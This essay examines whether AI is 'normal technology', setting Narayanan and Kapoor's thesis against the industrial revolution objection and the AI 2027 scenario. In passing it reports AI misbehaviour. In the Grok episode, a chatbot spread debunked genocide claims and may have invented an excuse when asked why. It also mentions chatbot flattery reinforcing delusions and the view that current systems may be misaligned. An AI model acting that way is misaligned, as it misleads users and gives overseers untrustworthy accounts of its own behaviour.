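# Whether transformative technologies such as those of the industrial revolution count as "normal", and what follows for AI

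## The thesis that AI is normal technology, and the objection to it

"Normal technology" is a term from the debate over how artificial intelligence will change society. Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, brought it into use in April 2025 with *AI as Normal Technology*, a long essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They argue that AI will affect society as earlier powerful technologies did, through a slow process of invention, application and adoption, and that people can and should remain in control of it throughout. They mean this as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat the technology. A normal technology can still be transformative. The essay counts electricity and the internet as normal, and Narayanan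 and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy too, though over decades. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species, autonomous and perhaps superintelligent, which governments could contain only by drastic measures.

The label is easy to misread. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal in which legal scholars recommend new work, expected it to lead to "constructive misinterpretation". In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor warned that readers who had come to accept the thesis because OpenAI's GPT-5 model disappointed them might not have understood it.

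The best-known rival view, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), appeared in the same month as the essay. It predicted that the impact of superhuman AI over the next decade would exceed that of the Industrial Revolution. In the scenario, as Scott Alexander summarized it in *Introducing AI 2027* on his blog Astral Codex Ten, AI programs become good enough at coding in 2027 to speed up AI research itself, superintelligence follows by early 2028, and the United States and China enter an arms race. This timeline was early even by its authors' own estimates. When the scenario came out, three of them had median estimates of 2028, 2031 and 2031 for "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, at least as well, and faster and cheaper. By November 2025, when they signed a joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI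 as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk, their medians had moved to 2030, 2035 and 2033.

### General-purpose technologies and how they spread

Electricity and the internet are what economists call general-purpose technologies. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's *General Purpose Technologies* (1992) defines these by three features. They are pervasive, meaning that they perform a generic function that a large part of the economy can use. They keep improving. They also have "innovational complementarities", meaning that advances in the technology make it more profitable for its users to invent things of their own, and those inventions make it more profitable to improve the technology.

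Steam power shows all three. Its generic function was continuous rotary motion, which at first nobody would have thought naturally suited to sewing, polishing or cutting. As engines delivered more power for the money, it became profitable to mechanize one job after another. Each step gave manufacturers more reason to design machinery that an engine could drive, and the growing market for engines made it more worthwhile to improve them.

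Steam power also limited how factories could be laid out. Belts and shafts carried power from the engine to the machines, so owners had to group the machines around the engine, regardless of the order the work required. Electric motors removed that constraint. They supplied under 5 percent of installed horsepower in American manufacturing at the turn of the twentieth century and over 80 percent by 1930. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg stress that the gain went well beyond cheaper power, because owners could now place each machine where it suited the work.

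Calling AI a general-purpose technology describes its reach and how it affects the rest of the economy. The definition does not address whether a technology is benign, quick or easy to govern, so the label is compatible with a great deal of misery or very little. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg worried that markets would exploit such technologies too slowly. Makers and users depend on each other's inventions, but each captures only part of the benefit, so both invest "too little, too late".

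Diffusion is the spread of a technology into use, including the changes in work, organizations and law that use requires. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish it from invention, which for them means new AI methods; innovation, which means making products from those methods; and adoption, which is the decision of one person or firm to use a product. Narayanan gave an example in slides for a World Bank conference. Large language models are the invention, a code editor with built-in AI is the innovation, and individuals who make simple apps with it are the early adopters. Fuller adaptation, in which people come to expect software tailored closely to themselves, is further off.

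Much of the thesis depends on the distinction. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a technology's benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy it, so it affects society only as fast as it diffuses, however fast its methods improve. Electrification is their model case. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity hardly raised measured productivity, because owners first had to redesign their factories around production lines and change how they hired and trained workers.

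### One period, several technologies

The industrial revolution was the shift to mechanized, fossil-fuelled production that began in Britain in the later eighteenth century. It was a period that no single technology defines. Economic historians often count several such revolutions. In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, published in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Kishtainy (2025) describes a first with steam as its general-purpose technology, a second, from the late nineteenth century, with electricity, and a third, from the late twentieth, with computers and communications.

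Even the first industrial revolution involved much more than steam. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018), part of an official American survey of science and engineering, lists the factory system, a way of organizing work, as a general-purpose technology alongside the steam engine. Workers turned the spinning jenny, a yarn-making machine of the 1760s, by hand, without steam.

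To compare AI with the industrial revolution is to compare one technology with the combined effect of many, along with the towns, laws and markets that grew up around them over several generations. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts, whose work Kishtainy reports, found that steam's own effect on productivity was smaller and slower than scholars had believed, and that the gains came only after 1830 because the industries that used steam were at first a small part of the economy. A forecaster who attributes all of industrialization to one general-purpose technology will therefore expect too much of the next one.

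AI, however, is not obviously one technology either. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor apply their view to the whole range of technologies called AI, and that range may be comparable to a cluster of looms, engines and factories. Kishtainy thinks a fourth industrial revolution may already be under way. Someone could still compare AI with the industrial revolution as a whole, but they would have to argue that AI is broad enough for the comparison to hold.

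Narayanan and Kapoor do not explicitly call the industrial revolution "normal", and their opening examples are single technologies. But later, when they discuss risk, they cite the period as a precedent for what AI may bring. It was a time of rapid urbanization with harsh working conditions, exploitation and inequality, which led to both industrial capitalism and the socialist response to it. If AI is normal, they write, large but not catastrophic harms like these deserve more attention than the catastrophes that other researchers fear. The objection that follows is therefore to what they conclude from this history, not that they overlooked it.

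### The objection and the four questions it runs together

According to the industrial revolution objection, calling AI normal is no reason for calm. Technologies of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor call normal have overturned economies, changed which states dominate others and transformed war. If AI is a technology of that kind, history would lead us to expect upheaval on a similar scale.

The LessWrong post *If AI is normal technology history is not reassuring* makes nearly the same argument. The journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks the essay is one of the wisest pieces on AI, also gives examples that support the argument. His *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) lists speculative bubbles, monopolies, lost jobs and early years of "safety chaos" among the things that are normal for a new technology.

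Whether the objection succeeds depends on what "normal" rules out. The word covers at least four questions: how large a technology's effects are, how fast they come, how predictable they are, and whether people stay in control. A technology can be normal in one of these respects but not in another.

The two camps disagree less about the size of AI's impact than their reputations suggest. In the Asterisk statement, both agree that AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor add that in the long run it could automate most cognitive tasks, much as machines took over most physical work after the industrial revolution. They expect plenty to remain for people to do, such as controlling AI systems and deciding how to use them. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether the industrial comparison is large enough even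 for their own forecast. When machines took over physical work, people moved to cognitive work, and it is unclear where they would move next. A category that includes both electricity and the automation of most cognitive tasks excludes very little by size, which leaves the word "normal" open to objection.

The two camps disagree mainly about speed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect transformation over decades. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply, predicts that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years and become far more capable as a result. It also distinguishes slow progress from continuous progress, since the word "gradual" can blur the two. An exponential curve has no jumps but can still climb steeply, so evidence that AI is advancing without sudden breaks does not show that it is advancing slowly.

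How a technological change affects workers depends on its pace. If machines take over most of a country's work over a century, many of the people in the declining trades will retire from them, and their children will learn others. If the same change takes ten years, it falls on one generation of workers in mid-career. Industrialization was slow, so its history can show that slow change hurts people, but it cannot by itself show that AI will bring fast change.

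The technologies of the industrial revolution were hard to predict. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that at its start it would have been useful to think about what an industrial world would look like, but futile to try to predict electricity or computers. Effects on particular people were no easier to foresee, and the first effects could mislead. The spinning jenny made yarn cheap, so cloth became cheaper, demand for it rose, and weavers' wages rose too. Then inventors mechanized weaving as well, and by the middle of the nineteenth century Friedrich Engels was describing hand-loom weavers in Manchester who worked eighteen hours a day for collapsing pay.

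Narayanan and Kapoor claim to be able to predict only the general pattern, in which applications lag behind methods and institutions take time to adjust. For what they cannot predict, they recommend resilience, which means building the capacity to absorb and respond to unexpected harms, rather than restricting the technology in advance. That is a sensible policy for people who expect surprises, and by recommending it they concede that a normal technology may produce serious ones. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) takes the point further, arguing that AI is far more unknowable than electricity or the internet.

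Writers on both sides sometimes conflate two meanings of "control". One is whether the machine does what its operator wants, and the other is whether the people a technology affects have any say in how others use it. A power loom did not pursue aims of its own against its owner, so it was controllable in the first sense, but the hand-loom weavers had very little control over what happened to them.

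Industrial history offers plenty of evidence on the second meaning but almost none on the first, because steam engines could not make plans. Yet the two sides disagree about the first. In their joint statement, they agree that people should treat every current AI system as possibly misaligned, meaning liable to act against the intentions of those who built or use it. Narayanan and Kapoor think that other safeguards can manage this risk, while the AI 2027 team expects those safeguards to fail as systems become superhuman. Both sides also accept that if strong AGI were developed and deployed within the next decade, the result would not be normal at all.

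The objection and the thesis rely on different questions among these four. The historical cases bear mostly on size, and to some extent on predictability. Narayanan and Kapoor are relatively calm because of speed and control. They reason that if effects arrive over decades and people keep control of the systems, there will be time to respond. Even if the whole history of industrial upheaval is granted, a critic still has to show that the time to respond was too short, or that nobody used it well.

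Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis because, they say, it involves classified capabilities and dynamics of its own. They illustrate the difference between military and civilian uses with nuclear technology, where states raced to build weapons but not power stations. Their prediction of slow, manageable change therefore covers only civilian AI. The essay makes no forecast about armies and the balance between states, so the historical record cannot contradict it on that part of the objection.

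## What Narayanan and Kapoor mean by "normal"

How much of the objection applies to Narayanan and Kapoor depends on what they are claiming when they call AI "normal". They have explained the word several times since April 2025, and in the later explanations they claim less than many readers had assumed.

### A description, a prediction and a prescription

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to make three claims, any of which could be false even if the others were true. They describe today's AI as a tool and argue that thinking of it as a humanlike intelligence does not help anyone understand its effects on society, though they note that whether it helps an individual user to think of a chatbot as a tutor or an intern is a separate question. They predict that large economic and social effects will take decades, which they offer as the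 median outcome without giving probabilities. Their prescription is that people should keep control of AI, which they think requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is hard to separate from their prescription. They reject technological determinism, the idea that a technology determines its own social consequences, so their forecast depends partly on what people decide to do. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say that human and political choices could produce radically different futures, including the one in *AI 2027*. This makes the thesis difficult to test. If AI did disrupt society suddenly, some people could conclude that the forecast was wrong, and others that governments had ignored the advice. Narayanan and Kapoor say they tried to make predictions that would show whether AI is behaving like normal technology,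 but they also present the essay as a statement of a worldview and leave most counterarguments for later work.

Narayanan and Kapoor call a technology "normal" if people build it, put it to use and can govern it. They define the word largely in opposition to the view, which they attribute to both utopians and dystopians, that AI is a separate species with a future of its own. Every technology of the industrial revolution was normal in this sense, including the steam engine and the factory system, regardless of how they affected mill workers. Pointing out that normal technologies have upended societies therefore doesn't contradict the definition.

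### The industrial revolution as a limit and as a precedent

The industrial revolution enters the essay in two places, and it does a different job in each.

In their introduction, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why they stop forecasting where they do. They describe a world in which AI is far more advanced than today's, people and organizations remain in control, and a growing share of everyone's job is controlling AI. They do not claim that progress ends there. They say they do not know what comes afterwards, just as nobody at the start of industrialization could have predicted electricity or computers.

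This is a reasonable limit to put on a forecast, but it works only if the stages come far enough apart. Roughly a century separated the early factories from the first central power stations, so the people who had to deal with electricity could study it when it came. If the two had arrived ten years apart, being unable to see past the first would have been dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor see no need to look further ahead because they reject "fast takeoff", a sudden and rapid climb in AI's capabilities. Their modesty about the distant future therefore depends on a fairly confident claim about how quickly AI will advance.

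They return to the period later, in their discussion of risk, as the precedent for social and political upheaval. In the introduction to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they write more briefly that if AI is normal, its downsides will probably mirror those of earlier technologies "deployed in capitalistic societies, such as inequality". They cite *Power and Progress* (2023), a history by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson of who gained from new technologies. Their wording implies that the harm comes from how a society uses its machines.

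If AI does turn out to be normal, Narayanan and Kapoor argue, drastic measures against an uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse.

Their argument is only against measures that rest on the difficulty of controlling superintelligent AI. The reviewer for Jotwell points out that it does not extend to laws on labour displacement, misinformation or the environmental costs of present systems. Someone could accept the whole essay and still want strong legislation on wages or working conditions, for the reasons that industrial history suggests.

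### What the word does not mean

Five months later, Narayanan and Kapoor admitted that they could have been more explicit about what "normal" does not mean. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say that it means neither mundane nor predictable. The effects of a powerful technology emerge from how people and the technology interact, so understanding the technology thoroughly is not enough to predict them. Cars and social media both surprised the societies that adopted them.

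Narayanan and Kapoor think the social effects of AI three to five years ahead are "anyone's guess", even considering only capabilities that already exist. The spread of chatbot companions surprised most observers, as did "AI psychosis", a loose term for delusions that a chatbot's flattery appears to reinforce. Many people had predicted that AI would be used to manipulate elections, but this had not materialized by September 2025.

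Narayanan and Kapoor find AI technology easier to forecast than its effects on society. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, published an essay predicting what AI would be like in 2026. They call its technical predictions eerily accurate. Kokotajlo conceded in a podcast discussion with one of them that its predictions about society were mostly in the wrong direction.

Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to describe the process by which a technology's effects come about. A seismologist could call an earthquake normal in much the same way, because it follows from a familiar mechanism, even if it killed people. Readers who took the word as reassurance were understandably relying on its everyday meaning, in which a normal event is one that nobody needs to worry about.

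Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. They write that in an ideal world the title would have been "AI as Technology", but they kept "normal" to signal an alternative to the exceptionalism that, in their view, dominates discussion of AI. On this account, the word identifies the camp the essay opposes and adds no information about how AI will affect anyone. Yet in the post where they expressed regret about the word, they also announced that they had renamed their newsletter, previously *AI Snake Oil*, after the essay.

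Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that they sort technologies into normal and abnormal ones and put AI in the first group. This is why they wrote "as normal technology" in the title and not "as a normal technology". People who raise the industrial revolution objection usually assume such a grouping. They reason that AI belongs with steam, and that because steam caused upheaval, AI may too. If there is no such group, neither alarming nor comforting conclusions about AI follow from its membership.

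Narayanan and Kapoor still need a group of past technologies to compare AI with. They say that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, and they recommend their framework as a historically grounded default against which to compare more exceptional accounts. A default drawn from history needs a reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate what a new case will be like. Anyone who relies on the slow spread of electricity as evidence also has to accept the mills and slums of the industrial revolution as evidence.

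The advice to treat AI like other technologies is also ambiguous, because societies have treated technologies very differently at different times. A government in 1830 would have responded differently to a dangerous new machine than a government would today. The advice is reassuring only if it means treating AI the way governments treat dangerous technologies now.

### The restated core

The guide reduces the thesis to a claim about cause and effect. Many steps lead from an improvement in AI's capabilities to a change in society, so individuals, firms and governments have many chances to shape the result. They can therefore worry less about how fast capabilities improve. Narayanan and Kapoor apply this even to AI that improves itself, because they think many of the limits on what AI systems can do lie outside the systems, and redesigning the systems can't remove those limits.

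Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to come slowly, however fast its capabilities improve. This is why they are impatient with readers who came to agree with them because GPT-5 was disappointing. On this reasoning, a weak model doesn't support their thesis, nor would a breakthrough undermine it.

In the restatement, Narayanan and Kapoor say that harm comes at deployment, which is hard to reconcile with their insistence that deployment is different from diffusion. A company deploys a capability when it makes it available in a product. Diffusion depends on how many people use it, for how long and for what. To illustrate the gap, Narayanan and Kapoor report that almost a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of users chose them on any given day.

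Yet deployment itself has become almost instantaneous. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with the dial-up internet of the 1990s, which reached people gradually because computers were expensive, connections were slow and there were few websites. Most people therefore had some practice before they used the internet much, whereas a new AI capability reaches everyone at once. Narayanan and Kapoor think this has made diffusion only slightly faster, but that it feels dramatically faster because people must constantly decide whether to use the latest thing.

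Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about productivity, since a firm that has access to a tool still has to reorganize its work. Some harms to individuals don't require that step, so the causal chain leading to them may be much shorter than the one leading to economic growth. A lonely person could spend the night talking to a chatbot without any company redesigning its workflow or any legislature changing a law, whereas the harms of the factory could not occur until someone built the factory.

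Narayanan and Kapoor divide their case into an economic argument and a safety argument. The economic argument is that better capabilities will not overcome the barriers to diffusion. The safety argument is that people can control AI even if it remains misaligned, and that doing so does not look particularly hard. The two arguments share only a few basic premises, so a reader may accept one and doubt the other. Industrial history is relevant almost entirely to the economic argument.

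Narayanan and Kapoor report that many readers find the causal claim almost tautological, and the two accept that description. They call it a very weak claim, worth stating only because people who hold the superintelligence worldview reject it and find their own view just as obvious.

But the claim that AI affects society through its use is compatible with good effects and terrible ones, and even with quick ones, so it cannot show by itself that drastic measures are unnecessary. To reach that conclusion, Narayanan and Kapoor also need the premises that the outside limits will hold, that control is feasible, and that superintelligence is incoherent or impossible, depending on how one defines it. Any of these premises could be false, and people can accept the causal claim without accepting any of them. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor write that anyone who shares their causal understanding subscribes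 to the thesis.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if someone achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly improves AI. They add that if they are wrong, they will probably be completely wrong. In 2025 the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly, who asked Narayanan what "normal technology" meant, gave a firmer version, in which even recursive self-improvement would fit the pattern. The footnote is more careful, but the two positions are compatible, since one can expect a pattern to hold and still know what would count against it.

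### When AI would stop being normal

In the joint statement in Asterisk, both teams agree that AI is a normal technology before strong AGI. They also agree that if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, it will not be a normal technology.

The statement also describes what normality looks like day to day. When AI becomes good enough to take over a task, the people who did it can probably switch to another. When AI takes over part of AI research, another part becomes the bottleneck, so progress speeds up but doesn't explode. AI functions mostly as a tool and cannot work alone for long, and industries hand tasks over slowly, as they come to trust it. Strong AGI would end this because it would, by definition, be at least as good as the best people at learning and adapting, so it would be better than displaced workers at moving to new tasks.

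This is the most concrete account of "normal" that Narayanan and Kapoor have signed, and it identifies a real difference between AI and nineteenth-century machines. A power loom could do a weaver's job but not the railway job the weaver might take next, so other work remained for people to do.

Even when other work exists, a particular person may not be able to get it. A fifty-year-old weaver with no other trade, in a town that depended on weaving, might never find other work. The statement requires only that workers will probably be able to switch, and sets no limit on how much they may lose in the process or for how long. A transition as harsh as that of the hand-loom weavers would therefore count as normal throughout.

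The two teams also describe the boundary with the same sentence but draw it in different places. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI is a property of a system and its environment together, and they do not think a laboratory can produce it by making language models larger. They think it would require a feedback loop with the real world, which would limit the pace. If strong AGI nevertheless arrived within a decade, their view would have failed or stopped being useful. If it came gradually, their framework might still help, though they consider the eventual outcome too distant to foresee. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next fifty years.

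For Narayanan and Kapoor, the early arrival of strong AGI would refute the thesis, while a slow approach to the same capabilities might not. This agrees with the subtitle of their May 2025 essay, *AGI is not a milestone*, which denies that any capability threshold will bring sudden effects. The *AI 2027* team judges normality by capability. In a footnote to the statement, they say that AI will gradually cease to be normal as it approaches strong AGI, and may do so somewhat before reaching it, especially if a long interval separates systems that can do many jobs from systems that can do nearly all. A system that could work alone for months but still failed at ordinary human tasks would fall into that interval, and the two teams' agreement leaves open whether to call it normal.

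### A radical break and an industrial comparison

The Asterisk statement describes what Narayanan and Kapoor expect in two ways that are hard to reconcile. Near the beginning, it says they expect gradual, year-on-year growth of the kind that came with electricity or the internet, "not a radical break in the arc of human history". Later, it says they think AI may eventually do to mental work something like what the industrial revolution did to physical work.

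The industrial revolution is as strong a candidate for a radical break in human history as anything in the last thousand years. It moved most physical work from muscles to machines, and most people in industrial countries now live in ways that a farm labourer in 1750 would not have recognized. A comparable change in mental work would also be a radical break, at least to a historian looking back.

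The way the text was written explains some of the mismatch. Nicholas Carlini, who brought the two teams together, wrote the first draft from conversations with them, and the others revised it until they were satisfied that it represented their views. The phrase about a radical break comes from the introduction, which summarizes each side in a sentence or two. It would be unfair to base a theory on that phrase, although Narayanan and Kapoor did approve it.

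A better way to reconcile these claims is to read "break" as referring to pace. Industrialization looks abrupt on a chart that covers two thousand years, but a spinner or a mill owner would have experienced a succession of machines and trades, with no great change in many years. Narayanan and Kapoor can therefore consistently hold that AI will feel gradual to those who live through it and still amount to a transformation by the end. But on this reading, we can't infer from their denial of a radical break how different the world will eventually be, or how much people will suffer on the way.

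Their comparison with industrialization is also more modest than it sounds. They say that industrialization automated most physical tasks "in the sense that" machines now do vastly more physical work than people do. This measures the amount of work, not the number of jobs. A crane can lift more than a large group of labourers, but building sites still employ labourers. By the same measure, computers automated arithmetic long ago, and accountants still have work. AI could come to do most of the world's cognitive work in this sense with nearly everyone still employed.

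Narayanan had already drawn the parallel with work in his 2025 World Bank slides, which use the industrial revolution to show that work has been almost totally redefined once before. The slides sum up the outlook as "Everything will change yet mostly stay the same." This is a fair summary of the position, but it leaves open which things change and for whom, and the industrial revolution objection is largely about those questions.

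### The word in 2026

By 2026 Narayanan was openly comparing AI to the industrial revolutions. When the political scientist Yascha Mounk asked him what it meant to call AI normal, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, he answered that the original paper begins by acknowledging that AI is a transformative technology, perhaps on the scale of electricity or "the various industrial revolutions". The paper's opening names electricity and the internet, so his spoken version goes further and makes clear that "normal" can include upheaval on an industrial scale. But he said AI would not transform the world in a year or two, because too many things have to go right between a rise in capability and its effects.

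Mounk was sympathetic. He recalled that in 2017 someone who has since become famous in Silicon Valley pointed out of a window at a green field and said that robots would be building skyscrapers there in eighteen months. In 2026 California's housing crisis was as bad as ever. But Mounk also said that even if the change takes decades, something on the scale of electricity still feels "pretty abnormal". Narayanan began his reply by saying that individuals, businesses and policymakers should take AI seriously, and that he and Kapoor would not have spent their careers on it otherwise. That answers the suspicion that they are complacent, but it does not make "normal" a natural word for something on that scale.

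In their writing, Narayanan and Kapoor now mostly apply the word "normal" rather than explain it. *At a glance*, a guide to their newsletter's main essays, lists a series of pieces that use the framework to examine particular occupations and institutions. In a February 2026 essay with Justin Curl, they argue that AI will not automatically make legal services cheaper. In another from June, subtitled "Coding agents as normal technology", they argue that AI has not replaced software engineers and will not. In May they asked whether AI's risks require extraordinary government intervention, and in the subtitle they urged readers not to skip "the hard work of AI governance".

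In these titles, "normal" refers to a method of studying an occupation by finding what actually slows its work and asking whether AI removes that obstacle. This is closer to the causal claim of the 2025 guide than to any judgment about how large or how harmful AI's effects will be. The method works well for studying one profession at a time, but less well for the question prompted by industrial history of what happens to a society when many trades change together.

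The planned book may take that up. In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor planned to finish it in late 2026 and publish it in 2027. In their list of essays, which runs to August 2026, they still describe the original essay as the one they are expanding into the book. They also still use the word "normal" there, and people still dispute it, some for reasons other than fear of superintelligence. Watters (2026), for example, rejected the label in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk in a series of critical perspectives on AI in education.

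### How much of the objection survives

Narayanan and Kapoor did not say that AI's effects would be small or that earlier technologies had been gentle, though some versions of the industrial revolution objection treat them as if they had. They compared AI with electricity in the second sentence of the essay, and the guide places their expectations for AI's effect on labour toward the aggressive end of the range among economists. The objection is a sound reply to readers who were reassured by the word "normal", but it repeats a point that Narayanan and Kapoor had already made.

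Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the central point that being normal does not make upheaval unlikely. Their clarifications concede this, although they would call it a restatement. Once "normal" describes only the route by which AI affects society, the label gives no reason to expect a mild outcome, and any such reason has to come from elsewhere in their work.

Narayanan and Kapoor do offer reasons elsewhere, and the clarifications leave one of them open to objection. They tell people not to "fret as much" about the speed of AI development, because the long process of deployment gives "us" many points of leverage. They use "us" to mean individuals, organizations, institutions and policymakers, who have seldom had equal leverage or wanted the same things. The slow spread of machinery in a cotton town gave everyone time, but only some people were in a position to use that time. The mill owner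 decided when to install the looms and Parliament decided what the law would allow, while weavers, most of whom could not vote, decided neither.

The definition of "normal" leaves open whether things would go better now. Narayanan and Kapoor expect even the relatively easy policies that both camps agree on to be a huge challenge in practice. To show why AI will spread slowly, they cite air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century equipment despite the enormous cost of failing to modernize it. An institution that takes decades to replace its own equipment may be just as slow to protect people from technology that others use.

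## The objection and what follows from it

Some critics of the normal technology thesis accept, at least for the sake of argument, that AI is normal, but reply that normal technologies have hurt a great many people. This is the industrial revolution objection. Several of the best-known critics instead argue that AI is not normal at all, and industrial history supports that argument much less.

### Who makes the objection

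David Manheim, who researches catastrophic risks, made the objection at length in May 2026. He agrees with the common view that technology is good for people on the whole, even if it creates some losers, but only when averaged over centuries. That average doesn't show how people fared during a large change. He thinks the two largest changes, to farming and then to industry, left most of the people they first affected worse off.

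Farming produced more food and therefore more people. Manheim argues that it also led to roughly ten thousand years of worse health and shorter lives, while the rich and powerful benefited from the larger populations and the wars these made possible. He says the bad phase of industrialization lasted closer to a hundred years. Factory work, pollution and disease killed people, and mortality rose sharply in the mid-nineteenth century, especially among children, though better sanitation later offset part of the rise. His claim that over a third of the British population worked in factories in 1840 is probably too high, because much manufacturing still took place in homes and small workshops.

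Vaccines, modern sanitation and infection control are exceptions, since they helped people immediately and kept helping them. Manheim thinks refrigerators, washing machines and bicycles are arguably similar. His explanation is that these things directly benefit whoever gets them. A technology that changes how people produce goods or organize themselves tends to give an advantage to people who are already powerful, often at others' expense. AI seems to be this kind of technology, though Manheim lists public health among the precedents it might follow.

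He also argues that the fact that AI has mostly been useful so far is weak evidence about what follows. Farming first brought more food, and industry first brought jobs and cheap goods, but in both cases the misery came later.

Manheim admits that his evidence is thin. He drew the idea from farming and industry, so those cases cannot also test it. To widen the sample, he asked ChatGPT to name the five largest technological transformations, and its list added writing, iron-working, and a combined category of electricity, computing and telecommunications. When he asked about their near-term effects, ChatGPT listed benefits. He then asked whether there was a plausible case that each had been bad for most of the people it first affected, and ChatGPT supplied one. That question would produce a plausible case against almost anything, so the three additions are weak evidence. One reader replied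 that factories did not create deadly cities or child labor, since large cities had been deadly since Roman times and poor children had always worked. The reader added that electricity and telephones had spread fairly smoothly, and Manheim conceded that electrification was arguable.

His forecast is correspondingly modest. If superintelligent AI exists in 2040 and its enthusiasts agree that things have turned out at least moderately well, he would give two-to-one odds that people widely agree there was some period when AI clearly did more harm than good. Because the earlier bad phases lasted ten thousand years and then one hundred, he thinks AI's could be shorter still, perhaps a single terrible year. But two cases are hardly enough to show a trend, and as he says himself, a short phase could still include a nuclear war.

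Thompson describes much the same history and finds it reassuring. His list of what is normal for a new technology includes how most of the troubles were resolved. The internal combustion engine put farm workers out of work but brought long-run growth. Meatpacking and coal mining were dangerous until regulators caught up, and the race between guns and armour settled into a new balance "without destroying the world". He and Manheim need not disagree about any of these facts, but Manheim's account ends earlier, while people are still suffering and before regulators act.

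### Critics who deny that AI is normal

Scott Alexander's reply for the AI Futures Project, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, makes a different complaint, as its title suggests. He never says that the industrial revolution was normal, or that normal technologies tend to cause upheaval. He mentions the period only when he estimates how far ahead Narayanan and Kapoor are looking. He infers from their remark about the futility of predicting electricity too early that whatever lies beyond their forecast is 50 to 100 years away. He calls this a guess and allows that they might have 25 years in mind, or 200.

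Even if the guess is right, Alexander argues, people should start preparing now, because we usually blame earlier generations for crises they could have prevented, such as antibiotic resistance and unaffordable housing. And even if superintelligence is impossible, people would still face machines as capable as "Einstein, Mozart, and Machiavelli all rolled into one", running many times faster than a person and copied at will. Neither camp would call such machines normal if they arrived within a decade. Alexander's argument depends on what AI may become, so the history of the cotton trade can't support or refute it.

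The camps are closer on diffusion than that title suggests. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), Alexander gives even odds that AI will be able to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, and even odds that it will actually do half of them less than ten years after it becomes able to. Medians can't strictly be added, but a rough combination of these two puts the automation of most office work in the 2040s, which is not so far from "decades". He also keeps some probability for AGI after 2045, partly because Narayanan and Kapoor think that possible. But he gives a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2027 and a 25 percent chance that the delay afterwards is under three years, and Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of a change that fast.

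Ethan Zuckerman, the media scholar who wrote the Prospect column on AI's weirdness, is deeply sympathetic to the thesis, but the word "normal" worries him because to him it implies machines that behave in ways people already understand. For about a day in May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answered most questions with debunked claims about a genocide of white farmers in South Africa. When the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci asked it why, it attributed the answers to its hidden instructions. Perhaps an engineer had botched those instructions, or perhaps the chatbot had made up a plausible excuse, which a malfunctioning steam engine could not do. Zuckerman finds either possibility strange.

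The writer who called the term a misnomer had read an interview with Narayanan, and took him to expect that chief executives would one day hand most of their large decisions to AI. To this writer, a system that could do most of Tim Cook's job at Apple seemed more like another intelligent form of life than a technology. Someone replied that a set of narrow tools might make those decisions between them, without anything close to a general mind. Neither argument relied on the industrial revolution.

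### How much the premises support

Written out as an argument, the objection has only a few premises:

1. AI is a normal technology, meaning that it affects society through invention, application and adoption.
2. The steam engine, the power loom and the other technologies of the industrial revolution were normal in that sense.
3. Those technologies brought upheaval to people who lived through their spread.

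It follows that a normal technology can cause upheaval, since a single example is enough to show this. The industrial revolution was a cluster of inventions and institutions, but the argument still holds because the power loom by itself went a long way towards ruining the hand-loom weavers. Narayanan and Kapoor accept all three premises, or something very near them, and they accept the conclusion too.

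A critic who says that upheaval is likely because AI is normal first needs to show how often normal technologies have caused upheaval. Laplace's rule of succession is an old way to estimate a probability from a short record. If *s* of *n* similar cases went a certain way, the rule puts the chance that the next one will too at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Suppose farming and industry are the whole record, and both were bad for the people they first affected. The chance that AI will be too is then 3/4. If we instead count all five of ChatGPT's transformations as bad, the chance is 6/7, or 86 percent. Adding Manheim's six exceptions, from vaccines to bicycles, lowers it to 6/13, or 46 percent. Nobody should believe any of these figures, because the rule assumes that the cases are independent and of one kind, and these plainly are not. But the answer clearly depends mostly on which cases are chosen.

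People also tend to choose cases by how they turned out. A list of the largest transformations will be full of upheavals, because technologies get onto it by overturning a great deal. This is a smaller problem than it seems, because both sides expect AI to be transformative, which makes bicycles and washing machines poor comparisons. A list of very large transformations is roughly the right one to consult, but it is very short.

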